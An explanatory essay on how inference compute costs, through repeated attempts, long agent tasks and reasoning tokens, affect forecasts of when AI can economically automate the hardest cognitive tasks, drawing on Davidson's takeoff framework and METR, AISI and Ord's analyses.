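# Inference cost and the compute needed to automate the hardest tasks

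## Compute for training a model and compute for running it

Training compute is the computation a developer uses once to produce an AI model. Over weeks or months, a program adjusts the model's billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts text well and does the tasks on which the developer grades it. Inference compute (also called runtime or test-time compute) is the computation people use each time they run the trained model. The unit for both is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication on a chip.

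Developers can spread the cost of training over all the tasks a model performs. A model that cost $1 billion to train adds $1 to the cost of each task if people use it for a billion tasks, and a tenth of a cent if they use it for a trillion. Inference costs can't be spread this way, because users pay for every attempt at every problem, even if each problem takes a thousand attempts.

Forecasts of AI automation often measure a task's difficulty by the compute needed to train a model that can do it. If running the model on the hardest tasks also takes far more compute, these forecasts understate the compute needed to automate them.

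### Tokens and the cost of an attempt

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word may be three or four. A thousand tokens of English are roughly 750 words. The model writes one token at a time, and for each new token the chips work through the model's parameters again. A common approximation is that this takes two FLOP for each parameter that is active for that token. The true figure is somewhat higher when the text is long, because the model also compares each new token with the ones before it. For training, the usual approximation is six FLOP per parameter for each token of training text.

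Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 6e24 FLOP (a 6 followed by 24 zeros). Generating a 500-token answer would take about 1e14 FLOP, so the model could generate about 60 billion such answers before it had used as much compute as its training did.

Companies that sell access to models charge by the token. They usually quote prices per million tokens, lower for the tokens that a model reads (input) than for those it writes (output). The cost of an attempt, meaning one complete run of a model on one task whether or not it succeeds, is then:

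cost of an attempt = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

Current reasoning models use more tokens because they write out long reasoning before they answer, and sellers bill that reasoning as output even where the user never sees it. Agents, which are models that take many steps with tools such as a code editor, also use more input tokens because they reread the growing record of their work at each step, though sellers often discount text that the model has just read.

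If the invented model costs $10 per million output tokens, the 500-token answer costs half a cent, ignoring input. If the same model writes 500,000 tokens of reasoning on a hard problem, the attempt costs $5 and takes about 1e17 FLOP. That is a thousand times the compute of the short answer, while the training cost is the same. Prices are only a rough guide to compute, since they also include the seller's margin and change with the market for chips, but buyers compare prices with wages.

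### Effective compute and the effective FLOP gap

The best-known attempt to quantify the difficulty of the last tasks uses training compute. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that can handle 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that can handle all of them. A cognitive task here is any part of work that the brain does, which includes a plumber diagnosing a leak but not turning the wrench. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. By that measure, automating the first 20 percent would be worth around $10 trillion a year, since world output was about $100 trillion and roughly half of it went to labour. He admits that the 20 percent starting point is fairly arbitrary, but a few one-off wins, such as driving, could carry AI past 5 percent, and by 50 percent the economy might already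 look very different.

Training runs from different years are hard to compare, because algorithms improve. Davidson's remedy is effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. He takes 2020 algorithms as the baseline, so that if 2025 software gets ten times as much out of each operation, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten. The effective compute in the largest training run is then a product of three things:

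effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Developers can raise any of the three, and a tenfold gain in one is worth as much as a tenfold gain in another.

Davidson defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can perform all cognitive tasks. The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can perform 20 percent of those tasks. His best guess is 10,000 times, or 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and he considers anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible. In his central scenario, AI can perform 20 percent of tasks once the largest training run reaches 1e32 effective FLOP, and 100 percent at 1e36. He interpolates for the levels in between, as he explains in a shorter post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. When he fed these and other guesses into an economic model and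 ran it 10,000 times with varied inputs, the median time to get from 20 percent to 100 percent was about three years.

The estimate of 4 OOMs is a compromise between conflicting evidence. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as big as GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed, from using both, that two more jumps of that size might take AI from automating a fifth of tasks to automating all of them, which would be a gap of about 5 OOMs. Extrapolated test scores gave a similar result, since language models were on course to need about 4 OOMs more training compute to solve some benchmarks than others. Evidence from human brains suggests a much smaller gap. A brain 10 percent bigger is associated with about 5 extra IQ points, so a brain ten times bigger would gain about 120 points, by an extrapolation that Davidson himself calls heroic. A model ten times bigger might need 100 times the training compute,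 which gives a gap of only 2 OOMs. He also thought that the practical difficulty of partly automating a job narrows the gap, because AI that can usefully do a fifth of a job whose tasks are intertwined may be nearly good enough to do the rest.

A reviewer objected to averaging these figures in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. People all have the same kind of brain, and someone who is better at one mental task tends to be better at others. AI is far more uneven, having passed the best humans in some fields before it could do anything useful in others. Evidence from brains therefore gives a lower bound on the gap, perhaps a very loose one, and when there are several lower bounds it makes sense to use the highest. That seems right, and it raises the estimate above 4. But the gap can't be wider than the distance between a system that falls short of the 20 percent mark and AGI, so anyone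 who thinks AGI takes little compute to train has to believe the gap is small.

The whole dispute is about training compute. A gap of 4 or 7 orders of magnitude measures how much larger the last training run must be, but not how many tokens the resulting model will use on each task.

### Performing a task and automating it

Elsewhere, Davidson accounts for running costs by distinguishing AI that can "readily perform" a task from AI that can "readily automate" it. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to rearrange their work around the AI and could finish doing so within a year if they made it a priority. One working copy is enough for AI to readily perform a task, but to readily automate it, there must also be enough inference compute to run copies in place of every human who does it. Davidson's full-length *Takeoff speeds report* uses e-mail as an example. If people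 write a billion e-mails a day, AI has automated the task only when the available chips can produce more than a billion equally good ones a day. Automating one task can also raise the compute needed to automate another. When AI takes over e-mail and the displaced workers turn to writing code, it takes more copies to replace everyone who codes.

In principle, then, AI could be capable of every task while the world had only enough chips to automate a few. Davidson doesn't expect this to matter much. He says that runtime compute is rarely a bottleneck and that switching from one definition to the other usually changes his results by less than a year, in notes to the summary on the website of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which he wrote the report.

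His reason is that training AGI would take a very large number of chips, which its developer could afterwards use to run it. He guesses that AGI needs 1e36 FLOP to train and 1e16 FLOP per second to run, both with 2020 algorithms. If the training run lasts four months, or about ten million seconds, the hardware must deliver 1e29 FLOP per second. That is enough to run 1e13 copies, which matches the Davidson figure of about ten trillion. If the hardest tasks take a thousand times as much compute to run, or 1e19 FLOP per second, the same chips could still do the work of ten billion people, more than the population of the world.

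On those numbers, the tail (the last, hardest tasks, which remain after AI can do most others) would hardly delay anything even if it took a great deal of compute to run. But that conclusion depends almost entirely on AGI taking 1e36 FLOP to train. The *Takeoff speeds report* also considers a case where training takes only 1e32 FLOP and the developer sets aside a tenth of the chips to run AGI. Those chips could run 100 million copies, or do the work of 100,000 people if each task takes a thousand times more compute than expected. Davidson accepts that inference compute can run short when training requirements are low. The compute needed to run AGI therefore matters more if training takes less.

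His simulation includes both a training requirement and a runtime requirement for every share of tasks that AI might perform. But the gap, which is the number people quote, does not include inference compute.

### The price of a task

Even if chips are plentiful, nobody will use AI for a job that a person does more cheaply. The full report acknowledges that its measure of what AI can perform leaves out what the AI costs. Davidson thought he could leave it out because compute was already cheap. An A100, a standard AI chip, then rented for about $1 an hour and performed about 1e14 FLOP per second. A common estimate for the human brain is 1e15 FLOP per second, so ten chips would match a brain for $10 an hour. Because compute keeps getting cheaper, he expected AI to be cheaper than people at any task as soon as it could do it.

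He qualified this in a footnote, saying that heavy demand might push chip prices back up and that the first AI to do a valuable task might be "very expensive to run, and then the price falls over time". In that case, he added, it would make more sense to track when automating a task becomes profitable than when AI first becomes able to do it.

The footnote deserves more weight than Davidson gave it. Ten dollars buys an hour of computing at the speed of a brain, which replaces an hour of human work only if the AI works about as fast as a person. An AI that needs a thousand tries to get one right, or a thousand times as much reasoning, would cost $10,000 for each human hour it replaced. The $10 figure is also uncertain. With the 1e16 FLOP per second that Davidson assumes for AGI elsewhere, the same calculation gives $100 an hour, before any fall in chip prices or improvement in software. A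 first success can also be expensive, as when OpenAI's o3 model set a record on a set of abstract-reasoning puzzles in December 2024 at a very high cost per puzzle.

We can't conclude much from high cost alone, though, because hard tasks are expensive for people too. The cost ratio is more useful. It is the cost of completing a task with AI divided by the cost of having a human complete it. If AI costs $1 for a job that a person does for $50, the ratio is 0.02. The ratio is the same if AI costs $200 for a job that a person does for $10,000. If AI cost $20,000 for that second job, the ratio would be 2, and the employer should keep the human.

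A model's time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress, is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a time horizon of eight hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person a working day. The wage for that day is known, but comparing it with the cost of running the model requires data that the time horizon doesn't include. Two models can have the same time horizon while one costs a hundred times as much per attempt.

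It matters whether the hardest tasks need more inference compute, relative to the cost of a human, than the tasks AI automated earlier, and how long any difference lasts. If AI costs 100 times as much as a human on a task and that ratio falls tenfold every year, the costs are equal after two years. That is a significant delay compared with Davidson's median of three years for going from 20 percent to 100 percent automation. If the ratio stays at 100, people keep the job.

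There are four main views, and more than one could be true, because the price of any given task could fall quickly even if the tasks AI has only just learned to do are always expensive.

- The hardest tasks will stay expensive to run, so full automation takes a good deal more compute than the effective FLOP gap suggests.
- Running costs rise only with the size of the task, and human costs rise along with them, so the cost ratio is about the same in the tail as elsewhere.
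- The first successes on a hard task are expensive, but better algorithms and cheaper chips soon bring the price below a human's.
- Inference compute can stand in for training compute, so a developer with plenty of chips could automate the last tasks with a smaller training run than the gap implies.

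## How more compute per attempt raises the chance of success

All four views depend on how much the chance of success rises with extra inference compute. There are several ways to use the extra compute, and each works only under certain conditions.

### Ways to spend more on a task

The simplest way to use more compute on an attempt is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. It can then try an approach, find an error and go back. This only helps if training has made the model good at catching its own errors. The reasoning also has to fit in the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. When the window fills, developers often have the model replace older text with a summary, which may leave out something important.

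A buyer can also run the same model on the same problem many times. Models choose each token partly at random, so the answers differ, and the buyer needs a way to choose between them. A majority vote picks the most common answer, which works if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. A checker, such as software tests or a program that verifies formal proofs, can pick out a right answer even if it came up only once in a thousand runs.

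Tree search uses compute to compare partial solutions. At each step, a program generates several ways to continue, scores them and extends the best, much as a chess engine does. With a poor scoring rule, the program may discard the only path to a solution. Without good scoring, the compute needed also grows quickly, because 30 options at each step produce 810,000 possible sequences of four steps.

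Agents use compute by acting and then revising. A coding agent runs its program, reads the error message and edits the code, so it needs an environment that shows when something has gone wrong. *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 article from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that gains from extra compute appear strongest in code, cybersecurity and mathematics, where agents can check their own work. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that models answer without tools, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

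### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Costs are easiest to work out for repeated attempts with a perfect checker. Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the others. A buyer who keeps going until the checker accepts an answer will make 1/p attempts on average, so:

expected cost per success = c / p

If an attempt costs $5, as in the earlier example of a long piece of reasoning, and p is 1 percent, a success costs $500 on average. Unlucky buyers will pay more. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, and setting this to 10 percent gives the number of attempts needed for 90 percent confidence of at least one success:

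n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − p)

If p is 1 percent, n is about 229 and the attempts cost $1,145. If p is 0.01 percent, n is about 23,000 and they cost $115,000. For small p, the formula is close to 2.3/p, so a task costs about a hundred times as much if the model is a hundred times less likely to succeed on each attempt.

Checking answers can also cost money. If checking costs v per attempt, the expected cost per success is (c + v)/p. If a person needs ten minutes to check each answer and p is 1 percent, each success takes almost 17 hours of checking on average, which would rule out many uses even if the model were free.

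### Tasks that no budget can solve

If p is zero, c/p is infinite. In principle p is almost never exactly zero, because a model that gives every string of tokens some probability would eventually write the right one. But p can be so small that it is zero for practical purposes. A program that picks 50 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a 1 in 10^250 chance of producing a particular 50-token answer.

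*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested how far repeated attempts could take the models of the time. On a set of competitive programming problems, Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02 percent with one attempt each and 7.1 percent with 10,000. The Pythia models, a family of small open models, solved none in 10,000 attempts. They may still have had a small chance of success on each attempt. If that chance were 1 in 100,000 on a given problem, 10,000 attempts would all fail about nine times out of ten. Someone who had spent $50,000 on 10,000 failed attempts at $5 each therefore couldn't tell whether another $50,000 was worth spending.

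Extra attempts also help little without a reliable way to pick out the right answers. In the same work, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, produced at least one right answer to 82.9 percent of a set of maths problems in 100 attempts per problem, and to 98.44 percent in 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues used majority votes and reward models (models trained to score answers) to choose among the attempts, the share of problems on which they ended up with the right answer rose only from 40.50 to 41.41 percent over the same range. Majority votes can fail because the most common answer may be wrong. If 10 percent of attempts give the right answer and 20 percent agree on the same wrong one, more attempts make it more certain that the wrong answer wins.

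Imperfect checkers have a similar problem when successes are rare. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1 percent of wrong ones. If p is 0.01 percent, it will accept about a hundred wrong answers for every right one, however many attempts the buyer makes. Real checkers make mistakes. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs and requests, had tests that gave different results when run again on the same code. In the programming contest data, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct.

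Spending more can raise a buyer's chance of success only where p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is not negligible and checking the result is cheap and accurate. Many tasks in software and formal mathematics meet these conditions, but a business strategy or a new drug may take years to check.

### Why a few hard tasks make a long tail

Extra attempts can greatly raise the success rate when there is a good checker to identify correct solutions. In 2024, Brown and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent of SWE-bench Lite problems with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 percent with a single attempt. Across several datasets, the share of problems solved rose smoothly as the number of attempts increased by a factor of up to 10,000.

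That smoothness is odd, because the chance of failing all k attempts at a single problem falls exponentially with k. It is (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Averaged over many problems, though, the failure rate fell only as a power of k, which is far slower. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference by how difficulty varies between problems. The share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k across problems. For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to 1 when p is well below 1/k and close to 0 when p is well above it, so the unsolved share is roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k.

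Now suppose that near zero the density of p goes as p^(b−1), where b is a positive number. A small b means that many problems are nearly impossible. The share of problems with p below some small value x then goes as x^b, and putting in x = 1/k gives:

unsolved share ∝ k^(−b)

Schaeffer and colleagues proved this, and also that under mild conditions a power law in the results requires a density of this form. To halve the unsolved share, k has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/b), which is 2 when b is 1 and about 10 when b is 0.3. The buyer's total bill rises less, about fivefold at b = 0.3, because solved problems need no more attempts. But each remaining problem takes about ten times as much compute as before.

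The hardest problems soon account for nearly all the compute. If p has this density all the way from 0 to 1 with b = 0.3, the median problem takes about ten attempts, while the hardest one in a thousand takes about ten billion. For any b of 1 or less, the average of 1/p over all problems is infinite.

The data fit this account reasonably well. Schaeffer and colleagues studied Pythia models on 128 maths problems and tried to jailbreak leading models (get harmful answers from them despite their safety training) with 159 prompts. In both cases, the failure rate on each problem or prompt fell exponentially with more attempts, and the averages followed power laws for every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct. Every prompt jailbroke that model within the number of attempts allowed, so no group of nearly impossible prompts slowed the fall in its average failure rate.

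The economy's tasks may not have a tail like this, and nobody has measured b for paid work. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear partly because benchmark designers aim for a wide range of difficulty, and partly because researchers are more likely to write about a neat pattern. The power law also describes only one model at one time. A better model changes p on every task, so the problem that takes this model ten billion attempts may take its successor only a few.

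### Long tasks and the half-life model

A task can also be hard because it is long. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long each took a skilled person. Success fell steadily with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. If half of its attempts survive an hour, a quarter survive two hours and an eighth survive three, as with radioactive decay. Writing T for the length of the task and H for the half-life, which is the same thing as the agent's time horizon:

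success = 2^(−T/H)

A longer task also takes more tokens per attempt. If the cost of an attempt is proportional to T, and failures come to light only at the end, dividing by the chance of success gives:

cost per success ∝ T × 2^(T/H)

The cost of an attempt and the price a person charges are both roughly proportional to the task's length, T, so the ratio of the agent's cost to the person's grows as 2^(T/H), where H is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of five hours would need two attempts on average for a five-hour task but 1,024 for a fifty-hour task. Halving the price of tokens would halve the cost of either task, while doubling the half-life would cut the attempts needed for the longer one from 1,024 to 32.

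An attempt's cost is only roughly proportional to T. For the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, AISI found that token use grew as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. But AISI's rule of thumb that a minute's work takes thousands of tokens and an hour's work takes millions implies much steeper growth.

The model's other assumptions are stronger. It treats a task as a chain of steps and assumes that failing any step fails the task, so an agent never recovers from an error. People evidently do recover, because in METR's data they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20 percent of the time on 12-hour tasks. A constant risk of failure predicts only 0.4 percent at 12 hours. (Ord's paper gives 6.25 percent, but his own formula gives 0.4.) Agents' results also deviated from the model. Constant risk implies that the task length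 for 80 percent success should be about a third of the length for 50 percent, but Kwa and colleagues found that it was between a sixth and a quarter.

Hamilton (2026) therefore fitted a Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts that wear out or settle in. It adds one number, κ, to the formula:

success = 2^(−(T/H)^κ)

This is Ord's model when κ is 1. With a lower κ, success falls more slowly on long tasks, as if the risk declined the further an agent got. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model he tested (between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones) and a value of about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of constant risk in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Hamilton also found that the Weibull curve fitted the data no better than METR's curve, which is logistic in the logarithm of task length. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry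 score* gives a rationale for a curve of that type by treating a task like a chess opponent whose strength increases with the task's length. In the simplest version, the odds of success are H to T.

The choice of curve makes an enormous difference to long tasks. If all tasks of a given length are equally hard, the average number of attempts per success is:

| Task length | Constant risk | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Odds of H to T |
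|---|---|---|---|
| H | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 H | 1,024 | 16 | 11 |
| 100 H | 1.3 × 10^30 | 59,000 | 101 |

A back-of-envelope model from early 2026 used a half-life of five hours, about $18 of compute for each hour of human work, and human labor at $150 an hour. With constant risk, agents were cheaper than people only on tasks shorter than about 16 hours, and a 40-hour task cost $180,000 in compute, against $6,000 for a person. The model's author then corrected it in light of Hamilton's work. With κ = 0.7, the break-even point rose to about 24 hours, and the compute for the 40-hour task fell to about $14,000. The corrected version also included human review of every attempt, which took a fifth of the task's length each time and added another $23,000 to the cost of the 40-hour task.

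Even the corrected model assumes that a second attempt has as good a chance as the first. Suppose an agent succeeds on 10 percent of week-long tasks. If it has a 10 percent chance on each task, ten attempts will usually be enough. If it always succeeds on one task in ten and always fails on the rest, retrying wastes money. METR's data fall between these two cases. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, meaning that a model succeeded every time or failed every time at a given task. If runs had been independent, about 60 percent would have been unanimous. Dividing the cost of an attempt by the average success rate therefore makes the hardest long tasks look cheaper than they are.

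Zhao also showed that we can't infer from Hamilton's curve whether risk declines during a task. Suppose some tasks are easy for their length and others hard, each with a constant risk. Agents fail nearly all the long, hard tasks, so their successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy ones. The success rate then falls more slowly with task length than it would if all tasks carried the same risk, even though the risk within each task never changes. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

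Repeated runs of the same task help to separate the two explanations. Under constant risk, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed about as often as a single run of a two-hour task. For the five leading models in METR's older data, Zhao found that both runs succeeded more often than that, which suggests that the risk rises as tasks get longer. He found no good evidence that the risk falls for any model. The result depends on assumptions the data can't test, such as that repeated runs fail independently, and it disappears in the newer data when the analysis includes only tasks that people were timed completing. It may also mean that human time is a poor measure of difficulty for AI. Still, it removes the main reason for thinking that agents become more reliable as they get further into a task.

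Nobody knows how fast the number of attempts per success grows beyond the task lengths that researchers have tested. The half-life model's figure of 1,024 attempts at ten half-lives is probably far too high as an average, though it may well be too low for some tasks.

### Reading a curve with a logarithmic cost axis

Most evidence on inference compute comes as a test-time scaling curve, which plots one model's success rate against the inference compute it used per task. The compute axis is nearly always logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies the compute, usually by ten. Ord explains in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that this can mislead, because a straight line looks like steady progress even though each equal gain in success takes several times as much compute as the one before. If raising the budget from $1 to $10 a task lifts a model's success rate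 from 40 to 50 percent, then on the same line reaching 60 percent takes $100 and 70 percent takes $1,000.

Ord points out that success rates from repeated attempts in *Large Language Monkeys* also rise in nearly straight lines between about 20 and 80 percent, so a straight line isn't a sign of clever reasoning either. The lines are nearly straight because the tasks vary widely in difficulty. If about as many tasks need ten to a hundred attempts as need a hundred to a thousand, each tenfold increase in budget solves about the same number of additional tasks. Over a wide enough range, the line has to bend into an S because the success rate can't fall below zero or rise above 100 percent.

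Progress can shift the curve to the left, so that the same results take less compute. It can also make the slope steeper, which helps more on hard tasks because the saving grows with the compute budget. Ord's example is alpha-beta pruning, which lets chess programs skip moves that can't affect their choice. At best it halves the exponent in the number of operations a search needs, reducing a million operations to a thousand. A higher plateau is better still, because the newer model can solve tasks that the older one couldn't solve with any amount of compute.

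Two points at different costs can't show which of these has happened, if any. Suppose an old model scores 30 percent at $1 a task and a new one scores 80 percent at $1,000. The old model might also have scored 80 percent with $1,000. OpenAI's first charts for its o3 model had this problem, since even the lowest o3 setting used over ten times as much inference compute as the low setting of its predecessor, o1. To compare models fairly, testers have to run them over the same range of budgets, unless one model scores higher and also costs less. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of agents that design circuit layouts, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.75 out of 1 with 11.2 million tokens per task, and GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, averaged 0.48 with 34.5 million. Extra tokens didn't make up for the weaker model there. But a token from one model can cost several times as much as a token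 from another, so the token counts don't show which model was cheaper.

### Whether newer models gain more from extra compute

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from AISI, is the most careful comparison at matched budgets. It tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, and added earlier results from two sets of cybersecurity tasks. Every model made five separate attempts at each task in each condition. On the main benchmarks, an attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens, 10 to 1,000 times the usual allowance. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half of the runs they were told whether each answer was right.

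Success rates kept rising well past the usual compute budgets on mathematics, expert-level exam questions and command-line tasks. At large budgets, newer models usually scored higher, solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. Letting models resubmit helped on every benchmark. Telling them whether they were right helped most on the exam questions and software engineering. Such feedback is close to a perfect checker, which an employer with a new problem usually lacks. Splitting a budget over several independent attempts worked best for questions that need no tools, and worst for tasks where an agent builds up its work step by step in a computer environment.

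In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80 percent of the time. The estimated time horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. That is seven times the task length for twenty times the tokens, so doubling the length takes about three times the budget. The budget is only a ceiling, though, and agents finish many tasks well below it. Among models from the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from it.

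AISI thinks this is because the curve has changed shape, so that newer models make better use of each extra token. But a curve that has only moved to the left could look much the same over a fixed range of budgets, because the newer model would be on the steep part of its S-curve while the older one was still near the bottom. To tell these explanations apart, testers would have to give older models budgets so large that the models stop improving, and testers rarely do this. The higher scores at large budgets somewhat support AISI's view. Progress wasn't uniform, though, since newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

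The last tasks to be automated would still be expensive. In an earlier study of cyberattack tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern in simulated attacks on whole networks, with no levelling off between 10 million and 100 million tokens. When this pattern holds, a model can keep improving with a larger budget, but each further gain of the same size requires doubling the budget again.

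Beyond some length, a single attempt may also be a worse use of money than several shorter ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured how the quality of agents' solutions to open-ended problems grew with the tokens they had used. Agents improved quickly at first and then slowed, until a single long session did worse than the same number of tokens spread over fresh starts. In past records, human contestants instead improved faster the longer they worked.

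## The case that the hardest tasks will stay expensive to run

Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who proposed the half-life model, has made the fullest case that costs will stay high. He uses METR's data to estimate what agents cost for each hour of human work they replace, and argues that the way developers now train models pushes that cost up.

### What agents cost per hour of human work

The time horizons that METR measures have grown exponentially for years, and forecasters often extend the trend to tasks that take a person a week or a year. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord pointed out that the trend leaves out cost. Over seven years, models had grown about 4,000 times larger and were generating about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Efficiency gains offset part of this growth, but nobody had shown how much. Agents' cost relative to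 people stays the same if the cost of a task rises in proportion to its length, but if it rises faster, the newest agents become less competitive with people even as their time horizons grow.

Ord measures a model's hourly cost, which is the cost of running it on a task whose length equals its time horizon, divided by that length in hours. The length is how long the task takes a human, regardless of how long the model takes. If a model with a two-hour time horizon uses $20 of compute on a two-hour task, its hourly cost is $10. The model fails half the time at that length, so each success costs about $40, or $20 per hour of human work.

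Ord worked from a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5, which plots the time horizon that several models reached at each level of spending. He could not use METR's total spending on each model, because METR keeps adding compute until the model's results stop improving, and sometimes continues well past that point. Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. The line for people is close to one of these, at about $120 an hour.

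The models' curves start out steeper and then flatten. The sweet spot is the point on a curve where the hourly cost is lowest. Before it, spending 10 percent more lengthens the time horizon by more than 10 percent, and after it by less. The saturation point comes later, where a 10 percent rise in cost adds only 1 percent to the time horizon. Ord admits that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it falls roughly where the curves visibly level off. If C is the cost and H the time horizon:

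sweet spot: d ln H / d ln C = 1

saturation point: d ln H / d ln C = 0.1

At the task lengths where they were most cost-effective, all the agents were cheaper than people. Their hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3. The agents cost far more near the limits of their abilities. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the start of its final performance plateau. GPT-5's cost rose from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full time horizon of an hour and a half.

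Running GPT-5 cost about $10 in total for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, or about 25 times as much for a task 2.7 times as long. At that rate, doubling the length multiplies the cost by almost ten. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, doubling the length multiplied the cost by only about three. The hourly cost rises whenever doubling the length more than doubles the total cost, so it rose with task length in both cases.

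It is not very surprising that a model gets expensive near its limit. More importantly, Ord claims that models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. If this continues, each new model will be further above the human price when it first manages its longest tasks, and practical use will fall further and further behind METR's trend.

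The evidence for that is thin. Ord had only a few models, he describes the correlation at the sweet spots as weak, and he didn't plot hourly cost against release date. Grok 4, released in 2025, was more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, but had the same lowest hourly cost. The most expensive models were all OpenAI's, and METR seems to have estimated their costs from the prices of the older o1. Ord suspects that the true costs were several times lower. If o3 cost a quarter as much, its hourly cost would fall from $350 to just under $90, less than a person charges. A later METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, also puts OpenAI's models closer to the rest, although models with longer time horizons still used more tokens.

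Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has also objected that the method overstates what agents need to spend. When a reader pointed out that everything depended on METR's work, Ord replied, in *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, that a subset of METR's data was enough to raise the question "but not to really answer it".

### Why better training may not lower the bill

Ord's other argument gives a reason to expect the pattern to continue. A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pre-training. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts problems, often ones whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to right answers more likely. Developers produced reasoning models by greatly expanding this second stage from late 2024. They pay for RL only once per model, but Ord thinks it mostly teaches models to make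 good use of longer reasoning, which buyers pay for every time they use the model.

To test this, he compared two Anthropic models in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). One was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, which he assumed Anthropic had built from the other, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He plotted scores against output tokens, drew a line through the reasoning model's results at various lengths, and measured how far the older model fell below the line. That distance is the gain from RL at equal length. The rest of the improvement came with outputs up to 30 times as long.

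| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer outputs | Share from longer outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition maths) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition maths) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The exact shares are rough, because they come from one pair of models and assume a straight trend line, which can't hold near zero. Ord says that longer outputs still account for most of the gain with a curved line. Dividing the credit is also a little artificial, because the older model couldn't have made good use of 30 times as many tokens without the extra training. But a buyer who wants the higher score has to pay for the tokens however we divide the credit.

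### Ten thousand times more reinforcement learning

Developers could still avoid long outputs if enough additional RL made models much better at any given output length. Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that this would take far too much compute. His main evidence is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published when it announced o1 in September 2024. One plots scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition, against the compute used for RL, and the other plots them against inference compute. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover a factor of about 100.

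Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from roughly 20 to 80 percent, while more RL raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. The RL line is about half as steep, so the same improvement takes twice as many orders of magnitude:

increase in RL compute = (increase in inference compute)²

Matching the effect of 100 times more inference compute therefore takes 10,000 times more RL compute, and matching three times more inference compute takes about ten times more RL compute. The 10,000 figure is rounded. Extending the straight line through 33 and 66 percent gives an estimate of about 4,000 times more RL compute to go from 20 to 80 percent, while an S-curve from zero to 100 percent gives about 11,000 times more.

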